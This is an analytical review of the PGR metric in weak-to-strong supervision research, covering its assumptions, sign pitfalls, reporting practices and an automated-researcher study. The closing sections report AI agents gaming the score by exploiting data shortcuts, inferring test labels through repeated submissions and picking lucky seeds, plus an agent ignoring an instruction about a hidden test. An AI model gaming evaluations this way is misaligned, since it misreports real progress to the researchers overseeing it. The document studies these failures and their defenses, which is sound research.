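This conclusion assumes that the supervisor's errors are determined by the input, that the student is flexible enough to represent them, and that training continues until the student fits the labels as well as it can. Random label flips violate the first assumption. Because a student can't predict them on new items, it does best by giving the more likely answer, which is correct as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. With unlimited data and a flexible student, PGR then approaches 1 instead of 0.

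Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze what happens without the second assumption. Their student is linear and can represent only some functions of the input. Training with unlimited weak labels passes on the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent and filters out the rest. For squared error,

$$\text{student error} = \text{ceiling error} + \text{inherited error}$$

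Substituting this into the formula for PGR gives

$$\text{PGR} = 1 - \frac{\text{inherited error}}{\text{weak error} - \text{ceiling error}}$$

In one of their examples, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A ceiling error of 2 and a supervisor error with two parts, 4 and 1, reproduce these values. If the student inherits only the smaller part, PGR is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If it inherits only the larger part, PGR is 1 − 4/3, or −0.33. PGR can therefore change sign even when the supervisor's and ceiling's errors stay the same.

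A fully flexible student has a ceiling error of 0 and reproduces the supervisor's entire error of 5, so its PGR is 0, as Burns and colleagues argue. A less flexible student can keep a positive PGR with any amount of data. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a different theoretical setting, where training on biased weak labels generally does not converge to the true function as data increases.

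Li and Cai also simulated supervisors of varying quality. When the errors were unstructured, the supervisors' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with their value to the student. With structured errors, the correlation was only 0.34. Li and Cai designed these supervisors for the experiment and leave open how large the effect is in practice.

### When training stops

The third assumption, that training continues until the fit is as good as possible, does not hold in the 2023 experiments, so their PGRs depend on when training stopped. On reward modeling, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse well before the end of the first pass through the data. They had not yet seen any example twice, so they were learning patterns in the supervisor's errors, not memorizing individual labels. When the two models were closer in size, the student's accuracy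 typically rose until the end.

Stopping training at the best point according to ground truth raises PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because noise slightly inflates the best test scores. If the accuracy gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling is 10 points, a 5-point rise in PGR is only half a point of accuracy, so luck could account for a noticeable part of it. The 15-point rise is harder to explain by luck.

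The stopping rule also affects comparisons between training methods. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, replacing a stopping rule based on weak labels with the ideal one raised PGR by about 15 percentage points for simple finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence term. Ideal stopping therefore reduced the confidence term's advantage by roughly 10 percentage points. Part of the term's benefit seems to come from preventing the decline late in training, which a better stopping rule might also prevent.

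Later work mostly agrees that long training reduces the gain. In simulations for *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, well-initialized students quickly overtook their supervisor, but over 2,000 steps their error slowly rose back toward the supervisor's level. To avoid this, the researchers trained their language models for only one pass. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which combines theory with language-model experiments, also concludes that strong models should avoid excessive training on weak labels.

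*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) qualifies this for a simple type of neural network. With abundant data, a student that stops early can outperform its supervisor, and further training can undo the improvement. But early stopping is not strictly necessary in the paper's setting, where the number of training examples is finite. By contrast, Medvedev and colleagues studied random feature networks in which the student trains on the whole distribution of inputs and must stop early to outperform its supervisor at all. The best stopping time therefore depends on the data and the models, so a fixed number of passes can suit one experiment but not another.

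### What to hold fixed when comparing PGRs

Two training methods are easiest to compare if both students learn from the same weak labels. Using two equally accurate sets of labels is not enough, because the errors in one set may be easier to copy or to average out than the errors in the other. The supervisor, ceiling, test set and prompts should also be the same, including any text in the prompts that reveals the supervisor's opinion.

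The same supervisor can provide more or less accurate training labels, depending on which questions are kept. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* kept only questions on which the supervisor gave consistent answers. With Llama 3 8B Instruct supervising Llama 3 70B on GSM8K math problems, this raised PGR from 7% to 99%. The floor did not change, but the remaining labels were more accurate, and in the MATH dataset stricter filtering also left easier questions and a different mix of topics. The result shows that the whole procedure works better, but not which of these changes was responsible.

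The amount of training matters as much as the labels. Both students should get the same number of weak labels, and their stopping rules should have access to the same information. Training both for the same number of steps is not always fair, because a student may learn the supervisor's errors sooner under one method. Researchers can choose each method's stopping point using a separate set of weak labels, and can also plot PGR over the course of training to see whether one method is better throughout or only at the chosen point.

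Equally accurate supervisors can make different errors, and a control can show how much this affects PGR. For each supervisor, researchers could train a second student on the same number of examples, using correct labels randomly flipped at the supervisor's error rate. Suppose two equally accurate supervisors lead to PGRs of 0.3 and 0.6, while random flips give 0.8 for both. The student can then learn well from labels of this accuracy, and the difference between 0.3 and 0.6 comes from the supervisors' patterns of error.

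## Negative, above-one and undefined values in published results

PGR can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and recent papers report values as low as −2.63 and as high as 1.34. Such values can be correct, since a student can do worse than its supervisor or better than the ceiling. But the same PGR can come from opposite results, because it doesn't show whether the gain and the gap were positive or negative.

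### The signs of the gain and the gap

| Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gain | Gap | PGR | Student's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 80% | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | between supervisor and ceiling |
| 70% | 82% | 80% | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | best of the three |
| 70% | 67% | 80% | −3 | 10 | −0.3 | worst of the three |
| 85% | 88% | 80% | 3 | −5 | −0.6 | best of the three |
| 85% | 82% | 80% | −3 | −5 | 0.6 | worse than its supervisor |
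| 85% | 79% | 80% | −6 | −5 | 1.2 | worst of the three |
| 80% | 82% | 80% | 2 | 0 | undefined | best of the three |

In the first three rows the gap is positive, so PGR has the same sign as the gain. When the supervisor beats the ceiling, the gap is negative, and every additional point of student accuracy lowers PGR. A PGR of 0 still means the student matches the supervisor, but a PGR of 1 means it matches a worse model. The row with a PGR of 0.6 is the most misleading because it looks like an ordinary success, although the student is 3 points worse than its supervisor. The student at 88% beats both other models but has a PGR of −0.6.

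### Students that do worse than their supervisor

When the gap is positive, a negative PGR means that the student trained on weak labels did worse than its supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports an example on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. The GPT-2 supervisor scored 64.91% and the Qwen-14B ceiling was 89.91%. The student trained with the confidence term scored 62.22%, for a PGR of −10.76%. Three of the six baseline methods in this comparison had a negative PGR. The gap was 25 points, so a narrow gap can't be the reason. With a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B at 78.92%, the confidence term reached a PGR of 32.85% on the same dataset.

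The size of a negative PGR is a poor guide to how much a student lost. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tested the Bayesian method of Cui and colleagues on the sentiment of Amazon reviews, with these results for two model pairs:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, familiar data | Qwen2.5-14B, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 69.74% | 66.34% |
| Student | 66.29% | 59.07% |
| Ceiling | 71.33% | 75.66% |
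| Loss against the supervisor | 3.45 points | 7.27 points |
| PGR | −217.89% | −78.00% |

The Qwen student lost twice as many points as the Llama student, but the Llama student's PGR is almost three times as far below zero because its gap was only 1.6 points.

### Ceilings below the supervisor

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B on four datasets and scored higher than the ceiling on two of them. The paper calls PGR invalid in such cases and prints a dash, but it still gives the accuracies. Applying the formula anyway shows what the dashes prevent:

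| Dataset | Supervisor | Ceiling | Training method | Student | PGR by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 89.4% | 89.1% | simple finetuning | 86.6% | 9.3 |
| HellaSwag | 89.4% | 89.1% | filtered labels | 90.0% | −2.0 |
| ETHICS | 89.4% | 86.5% | simple finetuning | 66.9% | 7.8 |
| ETHICS | 89.4% | 86.5% | filtered labels | 85.9% | 1.2 |

On HellaSwag, where models choose the ending of a sentence, filtering out uncertain labels made the student the most accurate of the three models, yet it has the lowest PGR in the table. When the ceiling model is less accurate than the supervisor, a student that falls between them gets an ordinary-looking PGR, such as 0.6, even though it is less accurate than its supervisor. None of the paper's students fell in that range, and readers can more easily recognize a value like 9.3 as abnormal.

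Printing a dash is the right choice, but anyone averaging the PGR column would then leave out the paper's largest drop from supervisor to student. On ETHICS, where models judge whether the behavior in short stories is acceptable, the student trained by simple finetuning scored 22.5 points below its supervisor.

Chance could explain the lower ceiling on HellaSwag. The difference of 0.3 points amounts to about 15 of the 5,000 test questions. The study also trained Mistral-7B on correct labels twice, with different data, once as a supervisor and once as the ceiling for another experiment. The two versions scored 89.4% and 90.2% on HellaSwag, so changing the training data alone can shift accuracy by more than 0.3 points. On ETHICS they scored 89.4% and 89.8%, which makes chance a less likely explanation for a ceiling 2.9 points below the supervisor. The study trained all models with the same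 settings, which may have suited Llama3-8B badly.

### Ceilings near the bottom of the scale

The same paper reports a PGR for its GSM8K math results because the gaps are positive, but the ceilings are only 7.4% to 12.6%. A likely cause is the prompt, which asks for the numerical answer on the first line and an explanation on the second, so the model must give the answer before working it out.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers on GSM8K. When the models answered directly, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 14.6% for the supervisor, from 80.4% to 30.9% for the ceiling, and from 75.2% to 13.6% for the student. PGR fell from 7.19% to −5.87%. A PGR based on direct answers is thus a poor measure of how well weak labels teach a model to solve problems by reasoning.

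The low scores in the reliability experiments also leave a very small gap between supervisor and ceiling. With Llama2-7B supervising Llama2-13B, the gap was 1.6 points, or about 21 of the 1,319 problems in the standard test set. The students scored between 5.5% and 6.5%, a difference of about 13 problems, and their PGRs ranged from −0.23 to 0.43.

When Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B, the earlier example of a 1-point gap, students scored between 9.2% and 12.4%, and PGR ranged from −2.43 to 0.85. The other version of Mistral-7B scored 12.6%, the same as the ceiling, so the gap would have been zero, to the printed precision, if that version had been the supervisor. These PGRs therefore depend on which of two similar training runs supplied the labels.

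### Scores above 1

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports PGR values above 100% for three of its four combinations of models and math datasets. Its method first filters for consistent answers, as described earlier. In a second stage, the trained student answers the discarded questions, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on the filtered set plus the new answers that pass a similar filter.

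The paper tried many combinations of thresholds for the two filters and highlights the best. The last column shows the average over all the second-stage combinations it lists:

| Strong model and dataset | Supervisor | Ceiling | Best student | Best PGR | Average PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 80.36% | 81.50% | 120.5% | 104% (16 combinations) |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 121.3% | 86% (15) |
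| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 48.36% | 75.66% | 72.94% | 90.0% | 84% (16) |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4% | 19.6% | 21.8% | 126.8% | 101% (13) |

A third round of the same procedure raised the best DeepSeek student on MATH to 22.4%, for a PGR of 134.15%.

Noise can explain why three students scored above 100%. They beat the ceiling by 15, 10 and 11 problems, and each lead is about one standard error if the errors of student and ceiling have a correlation of 0.5. Each student was also the best of 13 to 16 combinations. On GSM8K, the best Llama student is 1.6 standard deviations above the average of its 16 combinations, while the best of 16 results that differed only by chance would typically be about 1.8 above.

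The paper's own retest, which evaluated 13 of the DeepSeek students on about 5,000 MATH problems instead of 500, supports the same conclusion. Seven of the 13 had a PGR above 100% on the small test, but only three did on the large one. The student with 126.83% dropped to 107.24%, and its lead over the ceiling shrank from 2.2 points to 0.8. The highest PGR on the large test was 110.95%, a lead of 1.2 points. That is about two standard errors, assuming the same correlation and before correcting for picking the highest of 13 students.

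A poor ceiling better explains why the average student comes so close to 100%. The supervisors were the Instruct and Chat versions of small models, which their developers had already trained to answer questions. The ceiling was a pretrained model finetuned on the datasets' correct solutions. Students could therefore learn a way of reasoning from the supervisors' answers that was not in the ceiling model's finetuning data. The students also went through a second stage of training, on their own answers, and the ceiling model did not.

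The ceiling is not always an upper bound, so weak supervision could have a real advantage over correct labels. In the model that Li and Cai analyze, PGR never exceeds 1 because the inherited error can't be negative, but some other regression models allow values above 1. To test for a real advantage here, researchers could train the ceiling on correct solutions written in the supervisor's style and give it the same second stage. If the students still outperformed the ceiling on the large test, the weak labels would have contributed something that correct ones did not. The published numbers don't establish this, and on the SciQ science questions the same method reached PGRs of only 66% and 61%.

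### Leaving out results

EleutherAI reported results on 21 of 25 datasets. It excluded the other four, three ETHICS datasets and OpenBookQA, because the supervisor, student and ceiling all had a ROC AUC above 0.999. The gap between supervisor and ceiling on these datasets is therefore less than 0.001. For example, if the supervisor had an AUC of 0.9995, the student 0.9992 and the ceiling 0.9997, PGR would be −1.5, although all three models rank the examples almost perfectly.

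This exclusion is easy to defend because it depends on whether all three models reached the top of the scale, not on whether the student succeeded. It still limits the claim to tasks the small model has not mastered. Only one of the four ETHICS datasets in the original collection remains among the 21.

EleutherAI also cut some extremely low PGRs from a graph of its probe experiments. It mentions the cut and says the probes did poorly on many datasets. Cutting points from a graph makes the failures look milder, though it doesn't change any calculated average.

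Goel and colleagues excluded three weaker supervisors (SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B), which is a more consequential omission. With three students and 15 tasks, these supervisors would add 135 combinations to the 180 in the published analysis.

On some tasks, training on these supervisors' labels made the strong model worse than it had been with only a simple classifier trained on top of it. PGR may still have been positive on those tasks, because it compares the strong model with its supervisor rather than with its own earlier performance. Goel and colleagues also dropped HellaSwag because both weak and strong models often scored below 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

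Removing whole supervisors is less selective than removing only the failed runs, because it also removes those supervisors' successful runs. But the decision to remove them still depended on the results. The remaining data show what happens when a supervisor is good enough to help, but not how often that is the case.

Negative PGRs can be too common to treat as exceptions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* trained a supervisor on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label images corrupted in 19 different ways. Students trained by simple finetuning did worse than their supervisor, giving a negative PGR, on 11 of the 19 corruption types. Averaging only the eight positive PGRs would make simple finetuning look effective even though it failed on most of them.

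Excluding pairs with a small gap is more reasonable, since their PGR is mostly noise and its confidence interval may be unbounded. But a cutoff on the measured gap introduces its own bias. Suppose many pairs have a true gap of 6 points, chance moves the measured ceiling by a standard deviation of 2 points, and researchers keep only pairs with a measured gap of at least 6. The kept pairs' measured gaps average about 7.6 points, so a student that gains 3 points seems to recover about 40% of the gap instead of 50%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing pairs using one set of test items and calculating PGR on another.

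### Clipping to the range from 0 to 1

Another way to deal with extreme values is to replace every negative PGR with 0 and every PGR above 1 with 1. This keeps all the tasks but changes the average. Here are five invented PGRs:

| | PGRs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values | −0.6, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Clipped | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0.34 | 0.2 |
| Negative values removed | 0.2, 0.5, 1.2 | 0.63 | 0.5 |

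Clipping PGR to between 0 and 1 gives a student that falls far below its supervisor the same score as one that matches it. It also biases averages when measurements are noisy. If a method has a true PGR of 0 on every task and the measured values are normally distributed with a standard error of 0.3, the clipped values average 0.12. Adding more tasks reduces the noise in this average but not the bias. At a true PGR of 1, the clipped average is 0.88. Clipping therefore makes failed methods look better and successful ones look worse, which shrinks the measured difference between them.

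If the median PGR of an odd number of tasks lies between 0 and 1, clipping doesn't change it. Neither clipping nor taking the median corrects the PGRs of tasks with a negative gap, which can be misleading even when they fall between 0 and 1, such as a PGR of 0.6.

### How recent papers report PGR

Papers that use PGR now often print the accuracies beside it, which lets readers check the signs. They differ more in how they report uncertainty:

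| Study | Accuracies | PGR | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | all three models | yes | no error bars in the result tables |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* | all three models | yes | standard deviations over 3 or 10 runs for classification, in an appendix |
| *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* | all three models | yes | no error bars, but a retest on more problems |
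| Goel and colleagues | averages over tasks and model pairs | no | significance tests for correlations |

Goel and colleagues report the gain over the initial strong model instead of PGR because they doubt that the ceiling is an upper bound. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* gives the student's distance from the ceiling in points, which remains meaningful when the student slightly exceeds the ceiling. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a study of training models on human preferences, includes standard errors in its plots of performance against one of the method's settings.

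Printing the accuracies also helps readers catch errors. The text of *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* gives 18.2% as the accuracy of simple finetuning with Llama 3 on MATH, but its table gives 27.2%. Only 27.2% is consistent with the printed PGR of 36.17%, because 18.2% is below the supervisor's accuracy and would make PGR negative.

Many papers report PGR to more digits than the test set supports. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, the new method scored 90.6% on SciQ (PGR 70.83%) and the best alternative scored 89.6% (PGR 60.42%). If the test has 1,000 questions, as the rounding of the accuracies suggests, this difference of more than 10 percentage points in PGR comes from a lead of ten questions. The standard error of that lead is about ten questions, even if the two students' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

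The PGR in a table is not always calculated from the three accuracies listed with it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, one method scored 29.46% on satellite images with a PGR of 10.06%, and another scored 28.70% with a PGR of 13.24%. The table lists only one supervisor accuracy and one ceiling, and if both PGRs were calculated from them, the less accurate student could not have the higher PGR. The second method trains its supervisors on separate groups of data, so its PGR was probably calculated from a lower supervisor accuracy.

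The same paper summarizes its results as relative improvements in PGR. On shifted image data, its method had an average PGR of 16.09%, compared with 10.39% for the best alternative that also used three weak models, which the paper describes as a 55% improvement. The corresponding accuracies were 51.54% and 49.70%, a difference of 1.8 points. A relative improvement in PGR becomes arbitrarily large as the alternative's PGR approaches zero, and is meaningless when that PGR is negative.

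## PGR as a score for automated researchers to maximize

Researchers usually calculate PGR after they have designed a training method. In the April 2026 study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues had AI agents try to maximize it. The agents proposed training methods, ran the experiments and could get a score for every attempt. Their best PGR was 0.97, against 0.23 for two human researchers, but the agents also found ways to raise the score that involved no learning from the weak supervisor.

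### Models, tasks and scoring

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because there is a substantial gap between them and the supervisor does better than chance on the test tasks. The models are also small enough to finetune in under two hours, so the agents could try many ideas.

All three tasks are yes-or-no or either-or judgments:

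| Task | What the models judge | Training and familiar test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Math verification | whether an answer is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding verification | whether a program is correct | easier TACO problems | harder TACO problems |

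The agents improved their methods on chat preference, and the researchers kept math and coding for testing whether the methods transferred.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, sharing findings on a forum and code in a common store. Their environments contained no correct labels for the student's training data or the test data. To score a method, an agent sent its predictions to a server, which returned the PGR, with no limit on submissions. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed gaming only when the limit was extremely strict, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and gamed the score in the same ways.

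Each agent also received a short, vague research direction. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, mentions interpretability tools and reweighting the training data as examples. Without assigned directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR just under three times the human score.

### From 0.23 to 0.97

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preference. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

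Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents outperform human researchers, but the agents had more time and freedom. The two researchers worked eight hours a day for a week, or 112 hours combined, about a seventh of the agents' total. They tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the researchers' implementations. The result shows that a large automated search can beat a week of manual tuning, but not how the agents would compare with people working under the same conditions.

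The study describes five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | favors examples where the weak label agrees with a pattern in the strong model's internal representations | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | estimates where the supervisor tends to be wrong and corrects its labels | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's representations | 0.75 |
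| MDL curriculum | trains on the supervisor's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | weakens the labels of examples from which the student learns little | 0.62 |

Several of these methods rely on the strong model's existing knowledge as well as the weak labels, so PGR doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the supervisor. The study deliberately allows such methods and considers a wider range than Burns and colleagues did. The strong model's initial answers alone probably don't explain the high scores, because most of the baselines, which include a carefully optimized zero-shot prompt, scored only around 0.2.

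### Sixteen trained copies and the ceiling

The method that scored 0.93 trains 16 copies of the student with different random seeds. For each copy, it first looks for a direction in the strong model's representations that separates the two possible answers, without using labels. It then trains the copy mostly on examples where this direction agrees with the weak label. After that, it makes small random changes to the copy's weights and moves toward those that make the copy's answers more confident and more consistent when the order of the two replies is swapped. Finally, it discards the most extreme predictions for each test item and averages the rest.

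Averaging usually makes predictions more accurate, because copies trained with different seeds make partly different mistakes. Averaging would probably help a model trained on correct labels too. As with the extra training steps described earlier, PGR will be too high if only the student's predictions are averaged.

Here is an invented example. The supervisor scores 60%, a single student 76% and a single ceiling model 80%, and averaging 16 copies adds 2 points to either model:

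| Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| single, 76% | single, 80% | 0.80 |
| average of 16, 78% | single, 80% | 0.90 |
| average of 16, 78% | average of 16, 82% | 0.82 |

Most of the apparent improvement disappears when the ceiling models are averaged too. Students may still gain more from averaging than ceiling models do, because training on noisy labels may make them differ more from one another.

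It isn't clear which kind of ceiling the study used. Wen and colleagues describe it only as the strong model's performance with ground-truth supervision. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a third-party summary of the project's code documentation, gives the usual PGR formula with one number for the ceiling, `strong_acc`. That number could come from a single run, the mean of several runs or an average of several models' predictions. We therefore don't know how much of the 0.93 comes from combining copies. Training 16 ceiling models and averaging their predictions in the same way would show this.

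### Transfer to math, coding and Claude Sonnet 4

If the agents had merely adapted their methods to the chat data, the methods should fail elsewhere. The researchers applied two of them to math and coding. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not to add or remove any part of a method. Anthropic gives these results:

| | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method from chat preference | 0.94 | 0.47 |
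| Second method | 0.75 | worse than no improvement |

The best method scored 0.47 on coding, half its score on math but twice the human baseline. The second method relies heavily on the strong model's zero-shot answers, which are much weaker on code than on math.

These scores are better evidence than the 0.97 because the agents had not developed the methods on math or coding. They may still be slightly too high if the researchers used test scores to adjust the settings. The supervisor and student were also the same two Qwen models as before, so the test covers new data but not new models.

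The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The evaluation score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. This figure is a difference in scores, not a PGR.

Accounts of the trial differ on which method it used. Anthropic, its co-founder Clark (2026) in the newsletter *Import AI 454*, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* all say it used the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues report in their study that it used the EM posterior method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat preference. The study is the more reliable source here, and if it is right, the trial provides little evidence about whether the best method would work on a large model.

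The EM method starts from the strong model's preference between two replies, measured by the probabilities it assigns to answering "A" or "B". On the production data, these preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences badly, for instance by not letting the model reason before choosing. This is plausible but untested. Together with the second method's failure on code, these weak preferences suggest that such methods depend on a strong model that already does fairly well before any training.

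### How the agents gamed the score

PGR counts correct predictions regardless of how a method produces them. The agents found several ways to predict correctly that had nothing to do with weak supervision, and Wen and colleagues report that they had not foreseen any of these.

Some agents used shortcuts in the data. On math, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so an agent could judge answers by counting them. On coding, the researchers had taken programs from many different language models so that no single model's style would reveal the label. An agent sorted the programs by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Other agents wrote tests and ran the programs against them. This is a sensible way to find out whether a program works, but it bypasses both the supervisor and the student, so the resulting PGR doesn't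 measure what the student learned from the supervisor.

The agents also inferred test labels from the score. If an agent changes a single prediction and resubmits, the student's measured accuracy rises or falls by one item. With $n$ test items,

$$\text{change in PGR} = \pm\frac{1}{n \cdot \text{gap}}$$

On a test with 1,000 items and a gap of 20 percentage points, changing one answer changes PGR by 0.005, and the direction of the change shows which label is correct. The agents inferred the labels of the five items they were least certain about. If half of their original guesses were wrong, this would raise PGR by only about 0.013. But roughly 1,000 submissions would reveal every label in such a test. If the supervisor's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling 80%, submitting all the correct answers would then give a PGR of 2.

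Agents also selected lucky random seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

Anthropic writes that the gamed entries don't invalidate the results because it detected and disqualified them. This is easier to trust for code that runs test programs, which is easy to recognize, than for seed selection, because trying several seeds is a normal part of developing a method. The researchers chose chat preference for the main search because it was more resistant to gaming, but selecting seeds and inferring labels require only a scoring server, so both could work on any dataset. However, the 0.93 method averages 16 copies, which makes it less dependent on a single lucky seed.

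Agents in other projects have done similar things. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three research runs at Arcadia Impact, describes groups of four to six Claude agents whose work was scored on a hidden evaluation. One agent decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in the hope of a lucky result. A commenter on the post reports telling Claude explicitly that only a separate, hidden test counted, yet the last 13 of its 20 submissions were still the same algorithm with different seeds.

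### When a test set becomes a validation set

Researchers use a validation set to choose between methods during development and a test set to measure how good the chosen method is. The best of many scores is too high on average, as it is when researchers try several settings for the student, and only fresh data can show by how much. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited submissions, "essentially our test set is a validation set with an OOD split" ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, here the shifted data).

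*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) identifies three causes of false improvements in such a search. Picking the best of several candidates favors lucky ones, and testing over many rounds creates more chances for a lucky result. Both would happen even with new test data in every round. The third cause arises only when a test set is reused. Later candidates build on earlier scores, so the methods gradually adapt to the questions in that set.

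Selecting the student with the best test score could inflate PGR by chance, and the size of the effect can be roughly estimated. Suppose 1,000 students all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the test has 1,000 items. The standard error of each score is about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the best student will appear about 4.7 points better than it is, which adds 0.23 to PGR when the gap is 20 points. That is as much as the human baseline, but less than a third of the agents' improvement from 0.23 to 0.97. With a gap of 5 points, the same error would add 0.94. The study reports PGRs without the underlying accuracies or the size of the test set, so readers can't do this calculation with the real numbers.

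Studies of actual searches mostly find smaller effects:

- *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), an analysis of 2,047 datasets, estimates that reporting the best of 10 seeds raises AUC by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 by 0.026. The effect shrinks as datasets grow and practically vanishes at 5,000 examples.
- Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, compared programs that agents had selected for their scores with fresh implementations of the same ideas on 31 tasks. The selected programs were better by about 0.4 accuracy points in both of the setups tested, and a single task accounted for much of the difference.
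- Sun and colleagues had a language model propose changes to a classifier over 200 rounds. With existing methods for deciding which changes to keep, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements.

With a gap of 20 points, an advantage of 0.4 points adds only 0.02 to PGR. The false improvements in the third experiment also did little harm to the final classifier, since a much stricter procedure produced one about as good. They mainly distort the record of which changes helped, which is a bigger problem in weak-to-strong research because the search is meant to find out which training methods work.

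How hard an agent tries to raise the score seems to matter a lot. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude agents develop models on eight datasets while repeatedly checking a validation score. They then summarized each agent's approach in a very short prompt for a new agent that had never seen the validation data. With a prompt of 32 tokens (word fragments), the new agent largely reproduced the original performance. A prompt that short can't contain many details about individual validation items, so the original agents had mostly found methods that really work.

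When the agents instead had access to the validation data and instructions to maximize the score at all costs, at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Those advantages disappeared when a new agent worked from a short prompt. The agents in the PGR study fall somewhere in between, because they could not see the test labels but inferred some of them. The same check would be useful for that study. If a new agent could reach a PGR near 0.93 on fresh chat data from a two-sentence description of the method, overfitting could not explain much of the score.

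### Returning less information

The server could also reveal less. Sun and colleagues propose REUSE, a procedure that tells the agent only whether a new method replaces the current one. It considers only the test items that exactly one of the two methods gets right, and accepts the new method only if it gets more of these items right than chance could plausibly explain. Changing a single answer creates at most one such item, which is never enough for acceptance, so an agent could not infer labels in the way described above. In the experiment, REUSE accepted no false improvements.

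The protection makes real improvements harder to detect. The procedure requires more evidence with every round and every accepted method, because it allows for all the ways earlier decisions could have shaped the current candidate. Suppose the test has 10,000 items, each round has eight candidates, and a candidate and the current method differ in correctness on 20% of the items. By the paper's formula, with a 5% overall error rate, an improvement must be about 1.7 percentage points to be detected reliably in the first round, and about 5.6 points in round 200, after ten acceptances. With a gap of 20 points, an improvement of 5.6 points is a PGR increase of 0.28, so the procedure would miss most small improvements late in a search.

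Such corrections cannot detect a shortcut in the data. For example, choosing the most common answer to a math problem does improve predictions on new problems from the same source, so it correctly passes a statistical test for improvement.

Out-of-distribution tests did not expose every shortcut in this study. On math and coding, Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the data also did well on the shifted test data. A shifted test exposes a shortcut only if the shift breaks the pattern behind it. The most common answer can still usually be right on AIME problems, even though they differ from the training problems. Similarly, harder programming problems may not change how a program's style relates to its correctness. The server's PGR covered the shifted data too, so the agents were also selecting methods for their performance on it.

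Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents develop methods on several datasets and domains, then testing those methods on entirely new datasets and domains. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier study, had agents optimize several safety benchmarks at once.

### What a gradable score can automate

The authors chose weak-to-strong supervision because a single number measures success. They think agents can already automate research on such problems, and that the main difficulty is now designing good evaluations rather than having ideas. They also question how much research taste matters, since agents that run many cheap experiments may find good methods without knowing in advance which ideas are promising. Clark sees assigning research directions as the only meaningful human contribution to the study,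 but people also built the datasets, decided what the score should measure and disqualified the gamed entries.

Anthropic hopes that if agents find weak-to-strong methods that work across many domains, researchers could use those methods to train agents to evaluate work that no simple score can grade, such as scoping a research project. The company also cautions that the results don't make current models general-purpose alignment scientists, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. Wen and colleagues add that methods found on small models may not be best for large models. Reinforcement learning approaches, for example, mostly failed in their experiments because the models weren't capable enough.

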